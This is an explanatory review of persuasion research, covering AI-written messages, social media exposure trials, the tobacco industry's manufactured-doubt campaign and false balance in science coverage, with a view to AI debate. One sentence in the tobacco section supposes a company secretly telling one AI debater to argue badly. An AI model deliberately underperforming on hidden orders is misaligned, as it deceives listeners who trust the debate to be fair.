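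People thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than another participant, a social media influencer or an expert on the topic. When the message was about vaccination, people who thought an AI had written it said they were more receptive to it, and more willing to share it and look for more information, than people who thought an influencer had. In the gun-control experiment, people who thought the message came from an AI also felt slightly warmer toward people on the other side than those who thought it came from an advocacy group (40.5 against 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer").

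People can be receptive to an argument without accepting it, and Lu and colleagues call their evidence of attitude change preliminary. People can also be receptive to an argument that is wrong. Participants who supported vaccination, for example, read a case against it. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), Tormala says "our research is agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate".

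Other studies found no such advantage for AI. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, policy messages written by AI moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. People who thought a human had written the messages moved about one point more than people who thought an AI had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. The studies may disagree partly because they compared AI with different human sources. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a study in which people who knew the sources preferred vaccination messages from the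 CDC, the American public health agency, to messages from AI.

### What the mechanism predicts for a capable AI

No experiment described here measured certainty after people resisted an argument they believed came from AI, so the predictions that follow are untested. They are also about factual beliefs, while the original finding was about attitudes, and the two may behave differently.

If people see an AI as an expert, resisting it should make them surer than resisting another person would. But in the same studies, people thought the AI was less intent on persuading them. This could weaken the effect, because someone who doesn't feel attacked may not argue back, and so may not conclude that they have resisted anything. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

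A man who doubts that smoking causes lung cancer might hear the evidence from an AI he regards as extremely capable, and reply that his uncle smoked until he was ninety. If he thinks this is a good answer, he may conclude that his view must be right, since even this system could not refute it. The next argument is then less likely to persuade him, and he is more likely to keep smoking. If he sees that his answer was poor, he may keep his view but hold it less firmly, and a later argument could persuade him. The outcome depends on how he rates his own reply, and people tend to judge arguments for their own side leniently.

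The woman who rightly believes that smoking causes lung cancer probably believes it, like most people, because she trusts doctors, and she may not know the evidence. Being right would protect her only if it helped her answer arguments against her belief. If an AI gives her a fluent case that she can't answer, she may keep her belief but become less sure of it, even though the evidence hasn't changed. If she argues back, fails and gives in, Rucker and Petty's finding suggests that she will be surer of her new, false belief than if she had never resisted.

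People who like to think things through are probably the most likely to become more certain after resisting an argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in three experiments that such people were also harder for an AI to persuade. An AI arguing for the truth would then persuade many people who don't enjoy thinking hard, but leave some of the more thoughtful doubters more certain of their mistaken view.

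When two AI systems debate, a listener doesn't have to answer the arguments against her view, because the system on her side does it for her. She may take that system's success as a sign that her view has survived a serious test, or she may credit the system and draw no conclusion about her own view. The Iowa State experiments offer some support for the second possibility, since the strength of the attack mattered only to students who thought they had refuted it themselves. The way organizers introduce the debate could matter too, because announcing that each system will make the strongest possible case is much like the description that made Tormala and Petty's students more certain.

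## Following the other side on Twitter: the 2017 bot experiment and the Facebook trials

In most laboratory studies of opposing arguments, people spent a few minutes reading what a researcher gave them. In daily life they meet opposing views over weeks, mixed in with news, jokes and messages from friends. The best-known attempt to test this setting, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), found a backfire effect. In autumn 2017, the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money to follow a Twitter account that repeated messages from the other side. A month later, the Republicans who got the offer were more conservative than those who did not.

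### A month of opposing messages

A survey firm recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale, and Bail and colleagues combined the answers into one score running from liberal to conservative. The ten answers were highly consistent (a reliability of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum), so the score is a good measure of someone's general political position. It does not test whether their factual beliefs are accurate.

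A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot, an automated account, for a month. They said the bot would retweet 24 messages a day but did not say what kind. Democrats got a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one. The bots retweeted randomly chosen messages from 4,176 political accounts belonging to elected officials, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups.

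Participants could follow a bot without reading its messages, so the researchers offered up to $18 more for weekly quizzes about them. The bot also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it just before each quiz, so people could not look up the answer. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans agreed to follow a bot, and half of those who did could identify the animal. At the end of the month, participants rated the same ten statements again.

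### The effect of the offer and the effect of the messages

Bail and colleagues randomized only the offer to read the other side's messages for a month, so the safest comparison is between everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, and everyone who didn't. Researchers call the difference the *intention-to-treat effect*, or the effect of being assigned. Comparing people who read the messages with people who ignored them could mislead, because those who agree to read the other side may be more tolerant, more interested in politics or more in need of money than those who refuse, and any of these could affect how their views change.

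This understates what the messages did to people who saw them, because it averages in those who never looked. The *complier effect* corrects for that by assuming that the offer had no effect on people who didn't take it up:

complier effect = assignment effect ÷ share of the assigned group who complied.

If half of the group complied and the group as a whole moved by 0.1 points, the compliers must have moved by 0.2 on average.

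The published estimates below adjust for earlier views and twelve other characteristics. Positive numbers mean a move to the right and negative numbers a move to the left.

| Group | Republicans: people | Republicans: shift | Democrats: people | Democrats: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to a bot | 316 | +0.12 | 416 | −0.02 |
| Followed the bot all month | 181 | +0.19 | 271 | −0.04 |
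| Answered some quiz questions correctly | 121 | +0.31 | 211 | −0.05 |
| Answered all quiz questions correctly | 53 | +0.60 | 66 | −0.14 |

The Republican assignment effect is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). None of the Democratic shifts is statistically significant.

Most of the increase with compliance that Bail and colleagues describe among Republicans comes from dividing the effect of the offer, 0.12, by the share of people who complied. The 53 Republicans who answered every question were 17% of the assigned group, and 0.12 divided by 17% is about 0.7, close to the published 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.21 and 0.31 for the other two compliance groups, against the published 0.19 and 0.31. The figure of 0.60 also assumes that the messages had no effect on people who followed the bot but missed a question, which is hard to believe. The best estimates are 0.12 for the offer and about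 0.2 for following the bot.

An average shift of 0.12 is about a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly what would happen if every assigned Republican moved one point to the right on one of the ten statements. Bail and colleagues had predicted that conservatives would be more prone to backfire than liberals, and they conclude that the parties differed. That conclusion is weakly supported, because on the published figures the gap between the two shifts is only about two standard errors.

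Bail and colleagues also warn against reading their result as proof that opposing views polarize people in general. Most Americans did not use Twitter, and the study left out independents and occasional users. Unpaid users might have ignored the messages. The bots repeated politicians and other prominent figures, who are more polarized than ordinary voters, so some Republicans may have been reacting against elites. Others may have reacted to seeing more women or members of ethnic minorities, or to seeing more politics. Most importantly, the researchers could not identify what caused the backfire.

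### News from the other side on Facebook

Field experiments that could settle this are rare. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) found 496 articles on digital media and democracy, only 24 of which offered causal evidence.

One of the largest trials used news outlets instead of politicians. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 Facebook users in early 2018 and offered some of them subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and others up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. He didn't pay them to subscribe, and about half accepted at least one outlet. Compared with the control group, people offered outlets from the other side saw about 31 more posts from those outlets in the first two weeks, in a feed of more than 2,000 posts,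 and visited the outlets' websites 79% more often.

About two months later, political opinions had barely moved. The estimated effect was 0.005 standard deviations, and Levy found no sign that a backlash among some people was hiding persuasion among others. Affective polarization fell slightly. People offered the other side's outlets ended up 0.03 standard deviations less hostile toward the opposing party than people offered their own side's, and the difference was 0.06 among those who subscribed. Among subscribers, the gap in warmth toward the two parties shrank by about one point on a 100-point scale. Levy suggests that people came to understand the other party's reasons without finding them persuasive.

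Levy also suggests why his result differs from the Twitter one. A conservative who finds MSNBC infuriating can decline to subscribe, so the complier effect on Facebook applies to people who were willing to read the other side. On Twitter, people accepted $11 without knowing what they would see, and some saw posts they would never have chosen. Both results could be right for the people they cover. An AI system that shows everyone an opposing advocate by default would be more like the Twitter bots in this respect, while one that offers a second opinion on request would be more like the Facebook trial.

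In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to change users' feeds during the 2020 presidential election. They studied 23,377 people. For three months, Facebook showed the treated group less from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leanings, which reduced the share of such content from 53.7% to 36.2%. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of the eight attitude measures they had chosen in advance, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

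This is good evidence that seeing less from one's own side does little over three months, but it is weak evidence about hearing the other side. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and the share of content from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, or about 16 extra posts a day for an average user. Only about 7% of what a typical user saw was political, so perhaps one of those 16 posts was an opposing political message, compared with the 24 messages a day that the Twitter bot sent.

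### Paying people to read and watch the other side

Two other trials came closer to the conditions of the Twitter experiment, and neither found that people's opinions on the issues hardened. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) tried to create conditions in which a backfire should appear. For twelve days they gave liberals an incentive to read Breitbart and two other far-right sites, and conservatives an incentive to read Mother Jones and two other far-left ones. Participants read a political article of their choice every other day and wrote down their reaction. They spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each article, compared with 40 seconds for an ordinary visit to a news page.

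The final sample had 505 readers and 279 people in a control group. Readers did not become more extreme on the economy, climate change, immigration, gun control or Donald Trump, and neither did the strong partisans among them. Those who completed nearly all the reading became more moderate on gun control. Readers showed hints of feeling colder toward people who disagreed with them on particular issues, but these disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The researchers had expected mostly negative reactions to the sites, but for five of the six, more than half of the written reactions were neutral or positive. A Democrat who read a conservative's article on Trump and China reported "a new grain of respect for Trump".

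Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, studied regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative television network. CJR (2022) reports that 92% of them called themselves Republicans. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the researchers paid 304 people $15 an hour to watch CNN and left 459 others to their usual habits. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week in September 2020.

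As in the Twitter experiment, the participants were mostly Republicans whom researchers paid and quizzed for about a month while they followed the other side, this time by watching CNN. But their views moved toward the coverage they watched. They became more supportive of voting by mail, less likely to believe that Joe Biden wanted to abolish all police funding, and less positive about Trump. Two months after the trial, most had stopped watching CNN and the changes had faded.

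In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attribute the result to "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that each network leaves out news that would hurt its own side. Often the Fox viewers had never heard the facts that CNN reported, rather than having heard and rejected them. An opposing AI advocate could likewise supply facts that people have not heard.

### The most recent large trial

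Bail also worked on a much larger trial during the 2024 election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for up to six months. One version of the feed added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. This news made up at most 15% of all posts. Another version showed posts that defied political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.

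Across five versions, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth toward the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Added news reduced affective polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. The effect of posts that defied stereotypes was in the same direction but not statistically significant. People who got either of these feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The added news did not improve knowledge of current events.

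Researchers still describe the field evidence as mixed, for example in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026). That is fair, but the trials disagree less than this suggests, because some measured political opinions and others measured dislike of the other party. Levy found a small drop in dislike and no change in opinions. Of the trials described here that measured policy opinions, only the Twitter experiment found that people moved away from the views they were shown, and only in one party.

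### What the bot feed lacked

Party identity probably can't explain the backfire by itself. Breitbart and CNN are as clearly on one side as a senator's Twitter account, and people who read or watched them did not harden their views. Payment can't explain it either, since the Fox viewers were also paid. The backfire more plausibly came from the bot's short, unconnected messages, many of them from politicians, who often aim to rally their own supporters. None of the trials varied these features one at a time, so chance could also explain the backfire.

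Suppose a Republican who opposes stricter gun laws follows the liberal bot. She might see a senator's line about politicians in the pocket of the gun lobby, then a message about health care, then an appeal from a charity. The first message gives her no evidence about whether the laws would work. If she thinks of an objection, nobody answers it, and she may feel she has won the argument. The exam experiments suggest this could make her more certain of her view. If the message insults people like her, Velez and Liu's results suggest it could also make her more extreme.

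In an AI debate, both advocates address the same question, and each has to answer the other. The advocate for stricter gun laws would have to say what the laws are supposed to achieve and what happened where governments passed them. The other advocate might raise the woman's own objection, and then she would hear a reply to it. She also has to make a decision at the end, so she has a reason to compare the two cases instead of reacting to each message as it comes. Moderated public discussions are more like this than any social media feed. An AI advocate belongs to no party, although some listeners may suspect it of leaning toward one.

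A feed does have the advantage of being ongoing. The Fox viewers watched more than twenty hours of CNN in a month, and their views still drifted back within two months after they resumed their old viewing habits. A single debate lasts minutes, and a listener who then goes back to a one-sided source could lose whatever she gained from it.

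## The tobacco industry's campaign to keep the question open

The social media trials lasted months at most, but American tobacco companies spent about half a century telling people it was unsettled whether smoking causes disease. Their campaign is the best-known case of *manufactured doubt*, which is uncertainty that someone deliberately creates about a well-supported finding. It shows how people can become unsure of something true even when much of what they hear is accurate.

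### A strategy of holding on

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which had the largest circulation of any publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors at a New York hospital reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancers, and newspapers across the country covered it. In December 1953 the heads of six tobacco companies met and hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts these events, drawing on the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The companies decided to use science to counter the scientific evidence against them. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting research would serve them better than shunning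 it.

On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005), it appeared in 448 newspapers, and the government later argued that it falsely claimed that there was too little evidence to call smoking a cause of any disease and that the industry would pay for independent research and publish the results.

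The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to carry out the second promise, and hired a well-known geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. Weatherall and colleagues describe its main work as finding, funding and promoting research that contradicted the growing agreement that smoking kills. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized studies favourable to the industry and questioned the others.

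Later documents state the aim more openly. In 1968 a Hill and Knowlton executive gave an industry magazine this advice on headlines: "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!" (ColdType, 2017). A 1969 proposal at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson states that "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. Its writer hoped that "establishing a controversy" would let the company put across what the proposal calls the real facts about smoking (SourceWatch, *Smoking and Health Proposal*). In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described a "holding strategy" of nearly twenty years that created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

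Keeping the question open was enough for the tobacco companies, and proving cigarettes safe would have taken evidence that did not exist. Doubt could give a smoker who found it hard to quit a reason to put it off, and a legislator who preferred to avoid the subject a reason to wait for more research. A smoker who goes from 95% to 60% sure that cigarettes cause cancer still thinks they probably do, but he may well keep smoking.

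### What the companies knew, and when doctors agreed

Lawsuits and leaks exposed the tobacco companies' internal papers, so there is far more evidence of motive for this campaign than for most campaigns of persuasion. The Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds 14 million documents from tobacco companies.

The government sued the companies in 1999 under a law against organized crime. After a trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006) that they had falsely denied and minimized the harms of smoking for decades. She dated the start of the joint campaign to the 1950s, and found that the companies had recognized the link they were denying in their own documents from that time. She upheld most, but not all, of the government's fraud allegations.

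Her findings about the state of the science are more cautious than the government's. She found that the evidence grew from 1953 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the January 1964 report of the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, a review, gives an earlier date, 1954, as the year scientists considered the link proven. In 1957, Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking one of the causes of lung cancer, as *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* recounts, and in 1959 he called smoking a principal factor in the rise of the disease. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians published its own report in 1962.

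The date matters because justified confidence depends on the evidence available at the time. A doctor who was 80% sure in 1954 may have judged the evidence about right, but one who was still 80% sure in 1970 had missed a great deal. The companies' lawyers argued at the trial that it had been reasonable in the 1960s to say that nobody had proved the link. For the early years, that defence is partly right about the science. It doesn't excuse companies that publicly denied a link they recognized in their own papers, or that promised disinterested research and then published selectively. The defence also gets weaker with every year after 1964. In 1984 the R. J. Reynolds company was still telling readers of the *New York Times* that studies blaming smoking regularly ignored significant evidence to the contrary.

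In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the verdict against the manufacturers. It held that even a partly true statement can be fraud if the speaker intends it to mislead people about the facts. This covers a good deal of what the companies did, since much of the research they promoted was real.

### Misleading people with true results

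Suppose a new treatment succeeds 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Twenty-four research teams each try the new treatment on ten patients. The average team sees six successes, but with so few patients some teams have bad luck. The chance that a team sees four successes or fewer is the sum of the chances of seeing none, one, two, three and four:

0.0001 + 0.0016 + 0.0106 + 0.0425 + 0.1115 = 0.166, or about one in six.

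So about four of the 24 teams will honestly report that the new treatment did worse than the old one. A company that sells the old treatment mails doctors those four reports, whose numbers are all correct, and leaves out the other twenty.

Now take a doctor who is 95% sure, or 19 to 1, that the new treatment is better. She thinks it succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% of the time if it is worse. Each success she reads about should therefore multiply her odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and each failure should divide them by 1.5. A report of four successes and six failures has two more failures than successes, so it divides her odds by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If all four reports look like that:

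new odds = 19 ÷ (2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 2.25) = 0.74 to 1, or about 43%.

She now thinks the better treatment is probably the worse one. If she had read all 24 reports, with about 144 successes among 240 patients, she would have been practically certain that it was better.

Her mistake was to treat the four reports as if nobody had chosen them. If the treatment succeeded only 40% of the time, about 63% of the teams would have seen four successes or fewer, and the company would have had about fifteen bad reports to send. If she knew that 24 teams had run trials and that the company mails out every bad result, she would expect four bad reports from a good treatment, so receiving only four should make her surer that it works. But to reason this way, she has to know who chose the reports and how many others exist.

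Weatherall and colleagues studied this process in a computer simulation. Scientists choose between a familiar action that succeeds half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. They test whichever they favour, share results with some colleagues, and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new action and do no research. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on genuine results, but only those that favour the familiar action.

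In many versions of the simulation, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the falsehood. The policymakers followed the rules of probability but, like the doctor, took each result at face value. They also counted a result twice if they heard it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern stayed much the same.

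They describe the policymakers' beliefs as a tug of war. On average, each round multiplies a policymaker's belief in the better action by two factors:

new belief = old belief × (effect of the scientists) × (effect of the propagandist).

The scientists' factor is always above 1 and the propagandist's is always below 1. If their product is below 1, every further round of research takes the policymakers further from the truth, because it gives the propagandist more results that point the wrong way by chance. A company in that position gains from calling for more research. If the product is above 1, the propagandist can only slow the policymakers' progress toward the truth.

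The propagandist did better when studies were small, when the true difference was small, and when policymakers listened to few scientists. In the treatment example, if each team had treated 100 patients instead of ten, fewer than one study in 10,000 would have found a success rate of 40% or lower.

In another version, the propagandist runs his own honest studies and publishes only the convenient ones. This works best when he splits his budget into the smallest studies he can get away with. With money for 1,000 patients and a treatment that works 60% of the time, he could in principle run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the roughly 400 failures. Passing on other people's results was often more effective and cost less.

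The simulation only partly fits the history of smoking. Its results imply that a large effect is hard to hide, and the effect of smoking on lung cancer is very large. *Molecular mechanisms* cites research that followed healthy smokers and non-smokers over time and found that 35 cigarettes a day made death from lung cancer 40 times as likely. Few honest studies of that question could have reached the wrong answer by chance. The companies probably relied more on other results, such as inconclusive animal experiments or evidence of other possible causes of cancer. A true finding that something else also causes lung cancer does not weaken the case against cigarettes, but a reader can easily think it does.

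### How much doubt the campaign caused

The court case doesn't establish how well the campaign worked. The appeals court noted that the fraud laws punish a scheme whether or not it succeeds, so the government did not have to prove that the false statements had changed anyone's decision to smoke.

Sales figures are also ambiguous evidence of the campaign's effect. American cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954, after the first alarming reports, and then rose again, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*. The Frank Statement appeared at the start of that year, so the campaign may have helped sales recover, but the companies were also selling filtered and low-tar cigarettes, which smokers could take to be safer, and nicotine is addictive. Weatherall and colleagues add that smoking was an ingrained habit, even among doctors and legislators,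 and that the industry gave a lot of money to politicians. Change might have been slow even without a campaign. They offer their simulation partly as a way around this difficulty, since they could run it with and without a propagandist. The simulation shows what effect such a campaign could have, but it doesn't measure the effect of the tobacco industry's campaign.

In later lawsuits, the tobacco companies argued that the public had always known the risks of smoking, which would make smokers responsible for their own illnesses. The historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), described this new argument as "everyone knew but no one had proof" and called it rewriting history. Accepting it would mean believing that the companies' decades of expensive reassurance had not reassured anyone.

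The companies eventually lost the argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In recent surveys across 25 countries, 92.2% of smokers knew that it does, according to *Changes in knowledge of the major harms of tobacco smoking*. Fewer knew that smoking causes heart disease (84.7%) or stroke (75.0%). *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, a study of three national surveys, found that most Americans, smokers or not, considerably underestimated how many times more likely smokers are to get lung cancer. This belief about relative risk was also the one associated with whether people started smoking and whether they quit, and the association was stronger among people who were sure of their belief. We can't tell from these surveys whether the campaign caused the remaining errors, because people also misjudge many risks that nobody has lied to them about.

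Other industries used the same method. The tobacco company Philip Morris helped set up a supposed grassroots group, the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which hired the physicists Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer. Both became prominent in denying climate change, and from the 1990s the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, also cast doubt on climate science. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* adopts Oreskes and Conway's argument that others copied the tobacco campaign. The tobacco companies may not have been the first, since oil companies had used similar tactics from the 1920s to defend leaded petrol.

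### What would change with two open advocates

An AI that argues against the link between smoking and cancer because an organizer assigned it that side would use many of the same arguments as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, but the listener would know why it was arguing. The tobacco companies hid their motive by presenting the committee as a research body, and Kessler's opinion describes lawyers' part in special research projects the committee funded. Individual advocates also hid their interests. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes 1983 and 1986 reports whose author, J. J. Boddewyn, did not disclose his ties to the industry. Readers who trusted these sources had no reason to ask which studies they had left out.

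Knowing which side each AI is arguing protects a listener only if whoever runs the system has no hidden interest in the answer. A cigarette company could offer the public a debate between two AI systems and secretly tell one to argue badly.

The companies also benefited because nobody had the job of answering each advertisement in front of the people who had just read it. Doctors and officials replied instead in medical journals and in a long series of Surgeon General's reports. News coverage that gave the doubters equal space made the problem worse. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts how Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections in 2006 and how they appealed for years. The corrections appeared in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

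In a debate, if one AI cites only the four trials in which a new treatment did badly, the other can point out within minutes the twenty that were left out, and the listener can then judge how much the four show. But this works only if the other results are public. If a company ran all 24 trials and published only those four, the opposing AI could still point out who paid for them and how small they were, but it would find no other trials to cite against them. Debate is therefore a better defence against selective quotation than against selective publication, which calls for rules that make researchers register their trials and report every result.

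The effect of repetition is harder to predict. A single AI debate about smoking involves far less repetition than the tobacco industry's fifty years of advertisements, newsletters and press releases, but a popular AI service could stage the same debate for millions of people, and some of them would come back to it. A listener who treats each debate as new evidence makes the same mistake as a policymaker who counts one study twice. She also hears both sides repeated, though, which should limit the damage as long as she gives the stronger case more weight.

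Openly assigning sides to the two advocates doesn't make their tasks equal. The one who denies the link can succeed just by raising doubt, which is usually easier than establishing a fact. In a debate experiment the judge has to name a winner, so an advocate who only leaves her unsure may still lose. Someone who consults an AI at home doesn't have to decide and can come away thinking that experts disagree, which would have been enough for the tobacco companies.

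## Equal time for settled science: climate and vaccine coverage, and an AI that writes the other view

Reporters who quoted the tobacco companies alongside the doctors usually thought they were being fair. Giving each side a say makes sense in a story about a cigarette tax. In a story about whether smoking causes cancer, it produces *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

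Climate change is the standard example of equal time for settled science. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied how leading American newspapers covered global warming. Grimes (2019) cites their paper in *A dangerous balancing act* to argue that the press long gave people who deny human-caused warming about as much coverage as the scientists who had established it. In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, criticized the broadcaster for "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change, and blamed an over-rigid reading of the BBC's impartiality guidelines. A follow-up in 2014 found that the criticism still applied.

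In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might cause autism. Science and health reporters saw that his evidence was weak and mostly did not cover the story. Anti-vaccination campaigners then took it to general reporters as a human-interest story and urged them to report both sides. By 2000, according to Grimes, a tenth of all science stories in Britain were about MMR, and non-specialist journalists wrote more than 80% of those. Vaccination rates fell below the level needed to stop measles from spreading. Investigators later found that Wakefield's work was fraudulent.

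Grimes also blames balanced reporting for steep falls in vaccination against HPV, the virus behind nearly all cervical cancer. Uptake fell from 70% to 1% within a year in Japan, from 79% to under 17% in Denmark, and from 87% to about 50% in Ireland. Something clearly frightened parents, but these figures don't establish that equal time was the cause, because the same parents also saw alarming stories that made no attempt at balance. To isolate the effect of balance, researchers have to give some people a balanced report and compare them with people who did not get one.

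### What one expert on each side tells a reader

A careful reader can go wrong here simply by misunderstanding how reporters work. About 97% of climate scientists who publish research agree that humans are warming the planet, a figure that Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, take from several earlier studies. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that 97% of the scientists agree, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they are evenly split. She reads an article that quotes one scientist who accepts human-caused warming and one who rejects it. If she imagines that the reporter telephoned two scientists at random, the chance of getting one from each side is:

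if 97% agree: 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.058

if 50% agree: 2 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50

The article is 8.6 times as likely if the scientists are evenly split as if they agree, so this one ordinary news story should lower her odds that they agree from 9:1 to about 1:1.

The reporter looked for one scientist on each side rather than choosing at random, and he would have found them whether the split was 97 to 3 or 50 to 50. A reader who knows this should keep her odds at 9 to 1, because she is in the same position as a listener who knows that the organizers of a debate assigned the sides.

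Koehler (2016) found that telling readers how many experts took each position doesn't fully solve the problem. Readers who saw those numbers still misjudged the consensus after reading one comment from each side. Since they knew how the experts split, a mistake about how reporters find their sources can't fully explain the error. Perhaps people remember two quoted arguments of similar length better than a pair of numbers.

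Other experiments measured how certain people were of the science itself. Cook and colleagues cite findings that balanced coverage made people less certain about environmental science, the health effects of pollution, and the safety of vaccines in relation to autism, which Dixon and Clarke studied in 2013. The woman who rightly believes that smoking causes cancer could also become less certain after listening to two fluent advocates.

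### Perceived consensus and how much it matters

*Perceived consensus* is the share of experts a person believes agree on a claim. In the studies Cook and colleagues reviewed, the public's average estimate for human-caused climate change was between 57% and 67%, roughly thirty points or more below the real figure.

Some researchers call perceived consensus a "gateway belief". On their account, someone who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree becomes surer that warming is real and caused by people, and then more willing to support policies against it. Either step could fail. Someone may accept that scientists agree but think they are wrong, or accept the science and still oppose a carbon tax.

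Cook and colleagues tested how false balance affects each link. Their final sample was 714 Americans in five groups of about 140. One group read nothing. The others read a mock news article in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it and offered other explanations for warming. Before the article, one group read a short text about the 97% agreement, one read a warning that explained how the tobacco industry had staged a debate to confuse the public, and one read both.

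| What people read | Perceived consensus | Acceptance of human-caused warming (score) | Support for climate policy (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Balanced article | 63.5% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| 97% message, then article | 86.1% | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Both, then article | 83.9% | 3.53 | 3.61 |

The balanced article lowered perceived consensus by 5.4 points, and by more among people who strongly favoured free markets. The overall difference was barely statistically significant, and the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points. Acceptance of climate change and support for policy were also a little lower, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

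The 97% message had a much larger effect. People who read it before the article put the consensus 22.6 points higher than people who read the article alone, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. Their acceptance of human-caused warming was only about 0.3 standard deviations higher and their support for policy about 0.24 higher, and neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

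Researchers disagree about what to make of numbers like these. On one reading, a sentence or two of text shifted beliefs about the climate by perhaps a quarter as much as it shifted beliefs about scientists, which is a good result for so short a message. On another, people who have just read "97%" may repeat the figure when asked for a percentage without having taken it in, and answers to the more important questions hardly changed. The experiment can't settle this, because it did not change perceived consensus in isolation. The message could have affected acceptance directly, and the extra 22.6 points could partly reflect short-term memory.

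Researchers also disagree about whether such messages divide people. An earlier American study found that strong supporters of free markets became less accepting of climate change after hearing about the consensus. Another found that the message worked equally well on liberals, moderates and conservatives. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, it narrowed the gap in perceived consensus between strong supporters of free markets and other people, but lowered trust in climate scientists among the strongest supporters. Backfire effects on factual beliefs have seldom held up in larger studies, so a general backfire seems unlikely here, but a loss of trust among some listeners is harder to rule out.

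If beliefs about the climate move about a quarter as far as perceived consensus, measured in standard deviations, then a falsely balanced article that lowers perceived consensus by a quarter of a standard deviation should lower acceptance by well under a tenth of one. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 3,000 people in each group, so the experiment is weak evidence that balanced coverage doesn't change people's beliefs about the climate. Small losses of confidence from many articles could add up, or each could fade before the next article.

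### Outnumbering the denier or warning the audience

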